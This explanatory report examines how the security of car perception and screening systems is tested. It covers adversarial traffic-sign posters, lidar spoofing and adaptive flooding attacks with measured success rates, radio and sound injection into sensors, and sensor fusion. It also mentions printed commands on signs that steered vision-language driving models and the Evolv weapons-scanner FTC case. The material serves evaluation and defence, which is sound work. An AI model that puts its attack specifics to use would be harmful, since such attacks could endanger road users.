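In the first three rows, stronger correlation helps hiding attacks and hurts appearing attacks. In the last row, the opposite happens. For instance, if an attack always failed at one particular distance, the car would detect the sign on every drive. A frame-level rate of 95% is compatible with any system-level hiding rate from 0% to 95%, so the system-level rate can't be calculated from it and has to be measured by counting whole drives. Researchers who have only video can at least report which frames failed, at what distance and on which drive.

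The timing of detections matters as well as the number of detections. A car that detects a stop sign 3 metres away has technically defeated the hiding attack, but it may still run the sign. An appearing attack can also come too late to have any effect. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which pedestrians carry the attack patterns past the vehicle, reports several cases where the model often detected a stop sign but the vehicle did not stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work.

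### A generated poster that did transfer

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues had much more success against production cars. Two of them had worked on the four-car study. They used an image generator to produce posters that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but most people do not. In a test on digital images, leaving the word STOP out of the design cut the share of people who saw a stop sign to 19%, while the detector still detected one in 82% of cases. Detectors seem to rely much less on the word than people do, and the attack exploits that difference.

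The team tested two cars from unnamed leading brands, one with a poster designed to look like a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other with a poster designed to look like a "Children Crossing" sign. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either directly ahead of the car or to the side. Each car drove past ten times per scenario while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored during one run would not count as a success in the next.

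The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. Ma and colleagues do not give the total number of runs, but one failure in 30 would be consistent with that rate. A run counted as a success if the symbol appeared, so the test does not show that either car would have braked.

The team tested braking in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for the generated poster in all ten runs and never stopped for any of three rival designs. One rival, the appearing attack of Zhao and colleagues, produced false detections too late for the car to act on them, so counting a single false detection as a success would have overstated its danger. In a separate outdoor comparison, that attack worked only within about 15 metres, while the generated poster worked from as far as 30 metres.

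In the team's frame-level tests, the speed limit poster did about as well as the posters shown to the cars, whatever the light. The stop sign poster did worse, especially at night:

| Poster imitating | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit sign | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues argue that spatial memorisation could turn even the 47.8% success rate at night into complete success on a real system. This is plausible for an appearing attack, since one or a few false detections at a useful distance may be enough. But they ran the production-car tests in sunshine, so the claim about night is still a prediction.

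The posters' main advantage was that they transferred better between detectors. In the digital comparison on stop signs, the method of Zhao and colleagues succeeded in 98.6% of images on the detector it was designed for, but averaged only 17% across eight detectors. The generated posters averaged 82.7%, although their rate on one detector was only 42%. Ma and colleagues admit that they do not understand well why their posters transfer, and that two cars and two types of sign may not represent the market.

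They also tested the posters against defences, using a detector they could run themselves. One defence, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Another, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

### Robust, or only missed?

The two studies used different attacks and may have used different cars, so the gap between 97% and 7% doesn't show that cars have become less secure. Wang and colleagues also tested hiding attacks, which a car's memory makes harder, while Ma and colleagues tested only appearing attacks. The later result does show that the failure of older attacks is a weak reason to trust commercial sign recognition in general, though not that C1, C3 or C4 would mistake the new posters for signs.

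A failed attack is stronger evidence that a car is robust if the attack usually beats vulnerable cars. Suppose a car is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable before any test. If a transfer attack beats one vulnerable car in ten, a failure raises the probability that the car is robust from 50% to only 53%. If the attack beats nine in ten, a failure raises it to 91%. Repeating a weak attack adds little evidence if it keeps failing for the same reason, as may well happen with patterns designed on the same two stand-in models.

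Memorisation cannot fully explain the failures either. C1 showed no sign of it, yet every attack on C1 failed. Memorisation also helps appearing attacks, so it cannot explain why any of those failed. Other possible explanations include that the classifier is more robust, that it differs too much from the stand-ins, or that another part of the system overrides it. For example, a car that also takes speed limits from a digital map might use the map's limit instead of the one its camera reads from an altered sign. That would protect the driver where the map is right, but the test result would provide no information about the classifier.

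There is still a good practical reason to take a failed transfer attack seriously. Most people who might deface a sign have no access to the car's software, so they can do little with published attacks that do not transfer. On this view, the four-car result is a fair estimate of the danger from copycats in 2024. The main objection is that a more capable attacker need not depend on transfer. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, although Wang and colleagues know of no general way to do this with a commercial system. The attacker could also buy the same car and test posters in an empty car park, which would be slow but needs no access to the software. And a car may resist attacks only until somebody publishes a pattern that transfers better, as happened within about a year of the four-car study.

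The same doubt applies to tests of defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a training method meant to make sign classifiers more robust. Its physical test put paper strips on a real 35 mph speed limit sign and had four academic models read photographs taken from four distances. The ordinary models got 6 of the 16 readings right, and the defended ones got 12. However, the strips had been designed against fixed target models, not the defended networks, so part of the improvement may only show that the attack transferred poorly. The paper leaves testing against attackers with direct access to the defended networks for future work. The greatest distance was also only 4.6 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in about a quarter of a second.

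Other studies from 2026 tested systems less like those in commercial cars. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) used an infrared display in front of signs to mislead academic classifiers. According to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), another team printed commands on signs to steer systems that process both language and images. The commands worked in 81.8% of simulated driving tests, and in a hallway a small robotic vehicle followed a sign reading "Proceed Onward" even though its output mentioned that it might hit obstacles. If makers put such models into production cars, the wording on a poster could be enough to attack them, and tests with altered stop signs would not reveal that weakness.

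Testers can narrow down why an attack failed without the maker's help. They can drive past an unaltered sign to confirm that the car reads it, and film the altered sign through the windscreen to check that it still fools the stand-in model at the same distance and in the same light. If the stand-in is not fooled, the print or the conditions are at fault, and the run can't be used to judge the car. If the stand-in is fooled and the car is not, the testers can try patterns designed on quite different models. Only the maker, or a laboratory with the maker's software, can design a pattern directly against the car's own classifier. If that pattern also fails on the road, over enough drives to give a useful upper bound on its success rate, there is much more reason to trust the car than there is so far to trust C1, C3 and C4.

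## False laser echoes and other interference with sensors

A sensor signal attack makes the measurement itself wrong, unlike a sticker on a sign, which only changes the scene. The best-studied attacks use infrared laser light, so people nearby may notice nothing. Most of the measured results concern lidar, which driverless taxis use to locate vehicles and pedestrians.

### How a false echo moves a point

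A lidar fires a short pulse of laser light and times the echo. Since the light travels to the object and back:

distance = (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

If an echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the lidar calculates that the object is 30 metres away (300,000,000 × 0.0000002 ÷ 2). If a stronger false pulse reaches the receiver after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar reports 15 metres instead. The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions, and the classifier receives the resulting set of points, called a point cloud. A false pulse can move a point nearer or farther, but only along the line the lidar was measuring at that moment.

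An attacker can make a false car or wall appear by adding points in the right shape. The attacker can also hide a real car by removing its points, either by scattering them to random distances or by moving them so close to the lidar that it discards them. Adding a chosen shape requires synchronisation, which means knowing when the lidar will fire each pulse. Scattering does not require synchronisation because the attacker can flood the receiver with false pulses that mask the real echoes.

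*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding as the more dangerous of the two because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Hiding is also harder to sustain because, as with traffic signs, it has to work over many consecutive frames.

### Nine lidars and three failed assumptions

Early attacks on lidar were weak. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues replayed false echoes to Baidu's Apollo driving software. It detected no false obstacle, because the echoes covered a much narrower angle and contained far fewer points than those from a real car ahead. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported adding at most 200 points reliably. Researchers therefore looked for sparse patterns that exploited weaknesses in the object detector. They tested almost entirely on one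 lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, and assumed that attackers could produce any pattern they chose.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. Using better optics and electronics, the team added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's point cloud, over more than 80 degrees. Faking a convincing car just ahead takes about 2,000 points over 15 degrees, so an attacker no longer has to find a weakness in the detector. Defences that look for implausibly sparse cars are much less useful against such an attack.

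The second assumption, that attackers can inject a chosen pattern of false points, held only for the VLP-16. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will come. Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends a pair of pulses with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the same gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Even the older Velodyne VLP-32c resists precise patterns, because it fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at equal distances.

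The third assumption was that these newer features would largely prevent spoofing. They do prevent synchronised attacks, but flooding the receiver still removed most of the points in the attacked area on several newer models:

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points added | Points removed by flooding | Share removed within the attacked angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78% |
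| Velodyne VLP-32c | two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 28 | 44% |
| Robosense Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | 25% |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 | 80% |
| Intel L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 | 91% |
| Hesai XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2% |

The raw counts are hard to compare because some lidars produce many more points than others. Percentages are more useful, but only alongside the angle they cover. The OS1-32's 44% applies to less than one degree, while the Helios's 25% covers a very tall field of view, much of it above anything on the road. In the central part of that view, the attack worked about as well on the Helios as on other lidars.

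Sato and colleagues attribute the OS1-32's low count of 28 points to their lack of a laser that matched its unusual wavelength. The mismatch may not be the whole explanation, because the L515 works at almost the same wavelength and lost 91% of its points. Either way, the low count is poor evidence that the OS1-32 is secure.

### From missing points to a collision

The team next used the measured errors to alter point clouds in software, then ran five object detectors on the altered clouds. The test scene had a vehicle at 15 distances, from touching the victim's bumper to 14 metres ahead. Without random timing, a false vehicle fooled the detectors in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, each detector's average rate fell to between 16% and 34%.

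Sato and colleagues recommend making the timing as random as possible, but their results do not always support this. Against a detector called PointPillars, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases with the smallest timing variation and 60% with the largest. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported any object overlapping the intended place, so widely scattered points may sometimes have triggered a detection by chance. A manufacturer would need to test its own combination of lidar and detector before choosing a setting.

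The training data mattered even more than the detector's design. Across the lidars with random timing, false vehicles fooled a PointPillars detector trained on the nuScenes dataset in 100% of cases, but fooled one trained on Apollo's data in only 10%. The nuScenes version could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, so it was easy to fool by adding false points but hard to make miss a vehicle by removing real ones. The opposite was true of the Apollo version. A supplier should therefore report how well the same trained model resists both attacks that hide real objects and attacks that create false ones.

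Fingerprinting at the XT32's level reduced the success of appearing attacks by only 3% on average, but it reduced the success of hiding attacks by 63%. The attacker could control only about 100 points, which may be enough to make a sensitive detector report a car that isn't there but too few to hide a real car that returns thousands of points.

In an outdoor test with real cars, five vehicles disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for 100 frames, or more than 10 seconds. The team tested collisions only in a simulator, where Apollo drove towards a parked car at 40 km/h and the attack began at a set distance. They ran each combination of lidar and distance ten times. Apollo never crashed without an attack. When flooding began 18 metres or more from the parked car, Apollo crashed in every run with three of the four lidars tested.

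The XT32 was the exception, with no crashes at any distance, even though the attack fooled detectors in up to 32% of cases. Occasional missed detections were probably not enough to make the tracking software lose the car. With no crashes in the 60 runs where the attack began at 15 metres or more, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 5%. This bound applies only to the flooding attack the team simulated, and a better attack appeared soon afterwards.

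### The attack that fingerprinting did not stop

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive attack on fingerprinting. False pulses can match the lidar's expected gap by accident, and denser pulses match more often, but firing them continuously overheats and weakens the laser. The team therefore concentrated the pulses in the short time when the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, which requires only a rough idea of the scan timing.

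Ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of points from two lidars with fingerprinting. Within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, the adaptive attack removed 96% of points from the XT32 and 100% from the Hesai AT128. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. The simulator result showing no crashes is therefore out of date as evidence for the XT32, although neither study ran crash simulations with the adaptive attack.

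The same team also tested the attack on a private road. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. An automatic system beside the road found the lidar and aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres.

The results at 60 km/h are easiest to interpret next to the detector's ordinary misses:

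| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, flooding | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% missed | 85% | 68% missed | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

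For the Horizon, the attack clearly worked down to about 20 metres, the braking distance at 60 km/h. The 96% may come from very few frames, though, because a car at that speed covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the lidar produced ten frames a second, four runs would give about 24 frames, and 96% would mean the detector found the pedestrian in one of them.

Against the AT128 lidar, the attack had no measurable effect at around 20 metres. Sato and colleagues report that its success rate dropped to 50% there and attribute the drop to their receiver sometimes missing the lidar's light, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of frames at that distance without any attack. Beyond 50 metres, the attack always hid the pedestrian, whom the detector otherwise found every time.

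The team also aimed a false wall at an older VLP-32c at 60 km/h. The wall averaged about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres. The team only counted points in this test and did not report whether a detector registered the wall.

In a test without an attack, a small self-driving platform running the open-source driving software Autoware.ai stopped 7 metres before an inflatable model of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the model at 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

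These tests show that interference with a lidar can affect a vehicle's braking. However, the self-driving vehicle used an older lidar, the VLP-32c, and grouped nearby points into obstacles by a fixed rule rather than with a learned classifier. The high-speed tests used newer lidars and learned detectors, but a person was driving, so no test combined these conditions with automatic braking. The team argues that the low-speed crashes could very likely be repeated at high speed. This is plausible, but the vehicle they crashed is quite unlike a commercial robotaxi. The researchers told companies about the problem before publishing, and acknowledge that private fleets may have their own defences.

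*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact. The road tests show that a well-equipped team can overcome the aiming problem on a straight, flat road, but the attack system was expensive and could not follow a target up or down.

### Stronger fingerprints in 2026

More complex fingerprints could make a lidar harder to spoof, but they can also shorten its range because eye safety limits the laser's total power. According to Sato and colleagues, splitting each measurement into *N* pulses gives each pulse 1/*N* of the power and reduces the range to roughly 1/√*N* of its original value, so four pulses would roughly halve it.

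Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, keep two pulses but vary their relative strength as well as the gap between them. Their lidar chip is designed to accept an echo only if

|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured strength ratio − sent strength ratio| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the errors the lidar tolerates. Both pulses hit the same object and lose the same share of their light, so the ratio survives the journey. An attacker would have to match both values, and they change with every shot.

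Under the flooding attack, the prototype measured 73% of points correctly with the new check and none without it. A pedestrian 40 metres away remained visible with the check but disappeared without it. However, the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than running it live on the chip. They tested indoors, and only against ordinary flooding. The 73% is a promising first result, but the check still needs testing against an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat it, because timing fingerprints also looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them.

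*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* points out that cryptography can protect the digital link behind a sensor but cannot authenticate the physical measurement. A lidar can try to recognise its own pulses in the light it receives, but the limit is more serious for cameras and microphones, which emit no signal to compare with what they receive.

### Light, sound and radio waves against other sensors

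*A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) brings together attacks that use sound, radio waves, lasers and other physical signals. Their effects range from causing faults to influencing the sensor's output to controlling it. *Sensor Security* further distinguishes attacks by frequency. An in-band attack uses the same frequencies as the genuine signal, like a false laser pulse sent to a lidar. An out-of-band attack uses other frequencies, so a filter or shield may block it without blocking the genuine signal.

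| Sensor | Energy used | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | light | glare hides part of the scene, or reflections inside the lens create false spots |
| Microphone | radio waves | the wiring picks up the signal, and the software receives sound that nobody made |
| Radar | radio waves in the radar's own band | a false echo gives the wrong distance, or a stronger signal masks the real one |
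| Motion sensor | sound | vibration moves tiny parts inside, and the sensor reports movement that did not happen |

The lidar road tests accidentally produced an example of camera interference. The aiming system used an infrared camera and a learned detector to find the lidar. At about 7 metres, the lidar's direct light caused a ghost reflection in the lens, and the detector mistook it for the lidar. Between 6 and 8 metres, a version that used single frames located the lidar correctly in 14% of frames. A version that used three frames located it correctly every time, because the ghost reflection did not persist.

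*Ghost Talk* reports that radio interference could insert false audio into the microphones of consumer devices from 1 to 2 metres away. It also found that interference under 10 watts could stop implanted heart devices from pacing, or make them deliver shocks, at up to 1 to 2 metres in open air. The distance fell to about 5 centimetres when the devices and their leads were in salt water, which imitates the human body better, so testing only in air would have overstated the range by a factor of at least 20.

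Ordinary interference tests don't show whether a sensor can withstand a deliberate attack either. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used radio energy to disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam. Lidars proved vulnerable despite strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility, which checks that electronic devices can work near one another. Such tests do not usually include a search for the most harmful signal. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, note that the range of possible attack signals is infinite, so a laboratory cannot test them all.

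### What the test record needs

A laser pulse can't be stored and sent to another laboratory as a silicone mask can, so a second team can repeat the test only if the first recorded the conditions. The most basic condition is signal power. The tester should measure it at both the source and the sensor, because the beam spreads with distance and must be stronger than the real echo when it arrives. The strength of that echo also depends on the target's material and distance.

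Aim can change the result just as much. In the road tests at 60 km/h, two wide beams removed 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 metres, while a single narrow beam removed 61%. A report should give the beam's width at the target and how often it covered the sensor, so that readers can tell whether an attack failed because the lidar resisted it or because the beam missed.

The record should state how much the attacker knew about the lidar's scan and how often the equipment stayed synchronised with it. The adaptive attack fired only after its receiver detected the lidar's light, so it failed whenever the receiver missed that light. With a better receiver, those failed attempts might succeed against the same car.

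The test record should include the sensor's firmware version because the firmware may control the pulse timing, fingerprint and filtering. An update could strengthen or weaken any of these without changing the label on the lidar. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* also considers malicious code that is hidden inside a lidar and that an attacker can activate remotely with a modulated signal. Testing a clean unit would not reveal such code.

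Researchers disagree about whether ambient light affects how many false points a laser can add to a lidar scan. An earlier team added about 2,500 points to a VLP-16 at night but only 1,600 by day, and attributed the difference to the lighting. Sato and colleagues added slightly more points outdoors than indoors and suspect that the earlier team's beam was badly focused. However, they report an outdoor daytime brightness of only 70 lux, which is about as dim as a hallway and far below the level in the sunny traffic-sign tests. Their explanation is much stronger if this is a misprint for 70,000 lux.

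Testers should also save the raw sensor data where they can. The point cloud contains only the lidar's processed output, while the raw data may show whether the real echo was still there.

### Does a second sensor help?

Combining several sensors, known as sensor fusion, seems a natural defence, because a laser aimed at the lidar need not affect the camera or radar. How much it helps depends on what the car does when they disagree. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar in 96% of frames, and the camera misses 5% of pedestrians anyway. Suppose also that an appearing attack makes the lidar report a false wall in 96% of frames, and the camera wrongly agrees in 1%. If the errors are independent, the results per frame are:

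| The car reacts when | Real pedestrian missed | Reaction to false wall |
|---|---|---|
| either sensor reports an obstacle | 4.8% | 96.0% |
| both sensors report an obstacle | 96.2% | 1.0% |

The first rule gives good protection against hiding attacks and almost none against appearing attacks, and the second does the reverse. Real fusion software weighs the sensors in more complicated ways, but it still has to choose between them when they disagree. The sensors' errors are also unlikely to be independent. At night, for example, the camera misses more pedestrians, so the car depends more on the lidar that the attacker has blinded.

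In Zhang and colleagues' chains of errors, a lidar attack that hides an object leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the sensor fusion. The attack must also be nearly continuous and at close range. Sato and colleagues believe that lidar often does dominate, because highly automated vehicles rely heavily on it. Their crash test is weak evidence for this, since the only obstacle detection they describe on the vehicle is lidar-based. They also argue that a second lidar may add little protection, because manufacturers avoid overlapping scans that would interfere with each other, and an attacker could use a second laser anyway.

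The choice of attack can make sensor fusion look more secure than it is. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) calls a lidar attack naive if it isn't designed to keep the sensors consistent with each other. A camera check should catch many such attacks, but an adaptive attacker would try to place false points where the camera already detects something. Li and colleagues, who reviewed more than 500 papers on the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, list the fragility of fusion among the problems researchers have overlooked.

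The best evidence in favour concerns a different task, estimating a robot's own position. Many robots do this by matching each lidar scan to earlier scans or a map, and false points can shift the estimate without creating or hiding any object. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated this on a moving robot and introduced a score for how vulnerable the matching is at a given place. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) developed a stronger attack that works in cities and indoors, where earlier ones often failed. They also built a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with data from motion sensors, which measure the robot's own movement. It detected the attacks accurately and reduced the drift in estimated position. Motion sensors suit this task well because a laser cannot reach them, but they can't detect a pedestrian ahead of a car.

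A car may be able to detect a flooding attack without a second sensor. Flooding leaves a random scatter of points that rarely occurs naturally, and Sato and colleagues expect software to detect it fairly easily. Reconstructing the scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the attacked point cloud is nearly random noise, with too little structure left to rebuild the scene. Its method instead uses the fuller signal that the lidar receives before reducing it to points.

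If the car detects the attack but cannot recover the scene, it can slow down or stop. That would prevent many collisions, but it would also let anyone with the equipment stop the car at will. A fair test of fusion would therefore run the complete vehicle with all its sensors, attack them one at a time and together, and count both collisions and unnecessary stops.

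## Automated screening for weapons and prohibited items

Security screening also has to balance missed weapons against needless searches. At airports, automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) search X-ray scans of cabin bags for items such as knives and guns. At schools, stadiums and hospitals, visitors walk through scanners such as Evolv Express. Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, as Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, written when he sat on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

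How much a missed item matters depends on whether officers look at every X-ray image or only at those the algorithm flags. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that one such algorithm is now approved for the second arrangement, called alarm-only screening. Officers then don't see the images the algorithm fails to flag, so they can't correct its misses.

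### Detection probability and false alarm rate

The two basic measures in screening tests are the detection probability, which is the share of threat items that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless bags or visitors that do. The miss rate, which is one minus the detection probability, corresponds to APCER in biometrics, and the false alarm rate corresponds to BPCER. The match is inexact because APCER is measured on attempts to interfere with the system. A screening test may instead use an ordinary knife in an ordinary bag, and its miss rate then measures only normal error.

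### One weapon among 10,000 visitors

Suppose 10,000 people enter a stadium and one carries a weapon. The scanner detects 95% of weapons and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless visitors. On average it produces 0.95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 0.2%

A guard would search more than 500 people for each weapon found. If each search took a minute, the false alarms would take over eight hours of staff time. The venue can reduce false alarms by raising the scanner's alarm threshold, which makes it less sensitive. The next table shows three hypothetical settings of one scanner.

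| Sensitivity | Detection probability | False alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 visitors | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99% | 50% | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Low | 70% | 0.5% | 50 | 1.4% |

The low setting misses 30% of weapons instead of 5%, but it looks best to anyone standing at the entrance because queues are shorter and a larger share of alarms are correct. The venue usually learns of a miss only if somebody uses the weapon.

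A serious incident can lead operators to raise a scanner's sensitivity. According to the FTC, an Evolv Express scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to detect more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require extra staff.

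In real deployments, the share of alarms that are correct varies widely with the number of weapons people carry. New York police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations in 2024 and reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. CBS News adds that officers recovered 12 knives and no guns. If every knife raised an alarm, about 9% of alarms were correct, far more than in the stadium example, because roughly one rider in 230 had a knife. *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* (Keller, 2025) cites more than 85,000 false alarms on laptops and five knives found over about eight months, or about one knife for every 17,000 laptop alarms. Those figures seem to come from the schools in Rockford, Illinois.

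The subway trial cannot provide a detection probability because nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed. Most trials at working entrances have this problem. They measure false alarms well, since nearly everyone who passes through is unarmed, but they can measure misses only if someone carries known weapons through the scanners.

Whether an attack works also depends on the alarm threshold. Suppose a knife normally scores 0.9 and an attacker reduces that to 0.5. A laboratory that sets the threshold at 0.3 would report that the attack failed, but a venue that had raised it to 0.6 to shorten its queues would let the knife in. An attack result is therefore useful to a venue only if the tester used the venue's threshold.

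### What European approval covers

European laboratories test airport equipment through a programme of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which has 44 member states. ECAC (2025) describes three phases in a full test: a small trial to decide whether the system is worth testing further, a larger statistical test against the required standard, and an exploratory test of performance the standard does not cover. For one class of explosives detector, the exploratory phase includes partly shielded threats, the closest example to a hiding attack in ECAC's description, but the result does not count towards the standard. All three phases take place in a laboratory, so they do not show how the equipment performs with tired officers or in busy airports.

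If a manufacturer changes only the detection software, the laboratory can test the new version on raw scans stored from an earlier full test of identical hardware. This saves a great deal of work, but the stored scans contain only the threats packed for that test, much as NIST's test contained only the attacks NIST had photographed, so testing a new physical attack would require new bags. Passes also don't expire, so a product can stay on ECAC's list until its standard becomes obsolete, even if someone publishes a successful attack in the meantime.

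In July 2026, the public list for prohibited-item algorithms, ECAC (2026), had entries from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. It specifies the software versions, scanners and tray part numbers, so an airport can check that it is using what the laboratory tested. It gives no detection probability or false alarm rate. ECAC also states that a listing is not an approval or certification, although Bielby's headline calls it one. National authorities remain responsible for approval and certification.

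The performance requirements are confidential, but manufacturers can ask their national authority for access. They receive provisional results only orally, with code names in place of the threats. If the product fails, the closing letter includes only the fact that it failed.

This secrecy keeps an attacker from learning from a leaked report which explosives get through. It also makes it hard for a manufacturer to tune its software to the test items, and NIST withheld its attack types for the same reason. But an outsider can't find out whether the standard for prohibited items requires 70% detection or 99%, how many trials support a pass, or whether anybody tried to fool the algorithm. A researcher who discovers a weakness can't check whether the laboratories already test for it.

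### US approval and covert tests

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) certifies equipment to its own standards, according to the website Aviation Souk. The TSA joined the European programme in June 2025, which should make it easier to compare their methods. An older American protocol for automated explosives detectors, from the National Academies Press, applies only to production hardware, not prototypes.

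In covert tests, undercover auditors try to carry simulated weapons or explosives through a working checkpoint whose staff do not know about the test. Unlike a laboratory result, the outcome depends on the officers as well as the machines, so it is closer to IAPAR, the rate for a whole system, than to APCER. If a simulated gun gets through, the algorithm may have missed it or an officer may have ignored the alarm, and auditors need a detailed record to tell which.

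The public rarely sees detailed results from covert screening tests. In DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general of Homeland Security reported weaknesses in checkpoint equipment, officers' performance and procedures, but kept the test results classified or restricted. HSToday describes a summary of covert tests on checked baggage that lists the same three kinds of weakness and leaves out the recommendations as well. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the TSA for having no deadlines for dealing with vulnerabilities, but did not publish the covert test results behind that criticism.

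The department imposed much greater secrecy on a report that the inspector general completed in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that auditors tested checkpoints after the government let passengers keep their shoes on, and questioned whether the equipment could detect threats hidden in footwear. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for the TSA's formal response. According to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*, a senator said that the GAO could not obtain the report either.

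Although the dispute concerns footwear rather than baggage algorithms, it shows a drawback of restricted testing. Potential attackers should obviously not learn of a weakness, but it is hard to see the benefit of hiding it from the agency that has to fix it.

### The Evolv case

Private venues have no equivalent of the aviation programmes, and many depend on what the supplier tells them. Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 American schools when the FTC took the company to court in November 2024. Evolv's chief executive had claimed that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

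The FTC's complaint accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims about detecting weapons and ignoring harmless items. In Ferguson's summary, Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity, and at settings that detected them better, false alarms rose to as much as 50%. Evolv had also advertised a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, as fully independent. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove unfavourable results from the report.

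The test took place at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that Evolv released a 25-page version and withheld a longer one of 52 pages. The two give very different impressions:

| Public report | Withheld report |
|---|---|
| Score of 2.84 out of 3 | Score of 1.3 out of 3 for large knives |
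| Many types of gun detected every time | Two very small handguns missed |
| | Large knives missed in 42% of 24 walk-throughs |

A miss rate of 42% in 24 trials corresponds to 10 misses. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 63%, so the test was too small to give a precise rate but large enough to contradict a claim that the scanner detects all large knives. The rate is also an average across different types of knife. Conor Healy of IPVM, the research firm that obtained the longer report, told BBC News that the scanner did not detect some categories of knife at all, which means an attacker who knew those categories could carry such a knife without disguising it.

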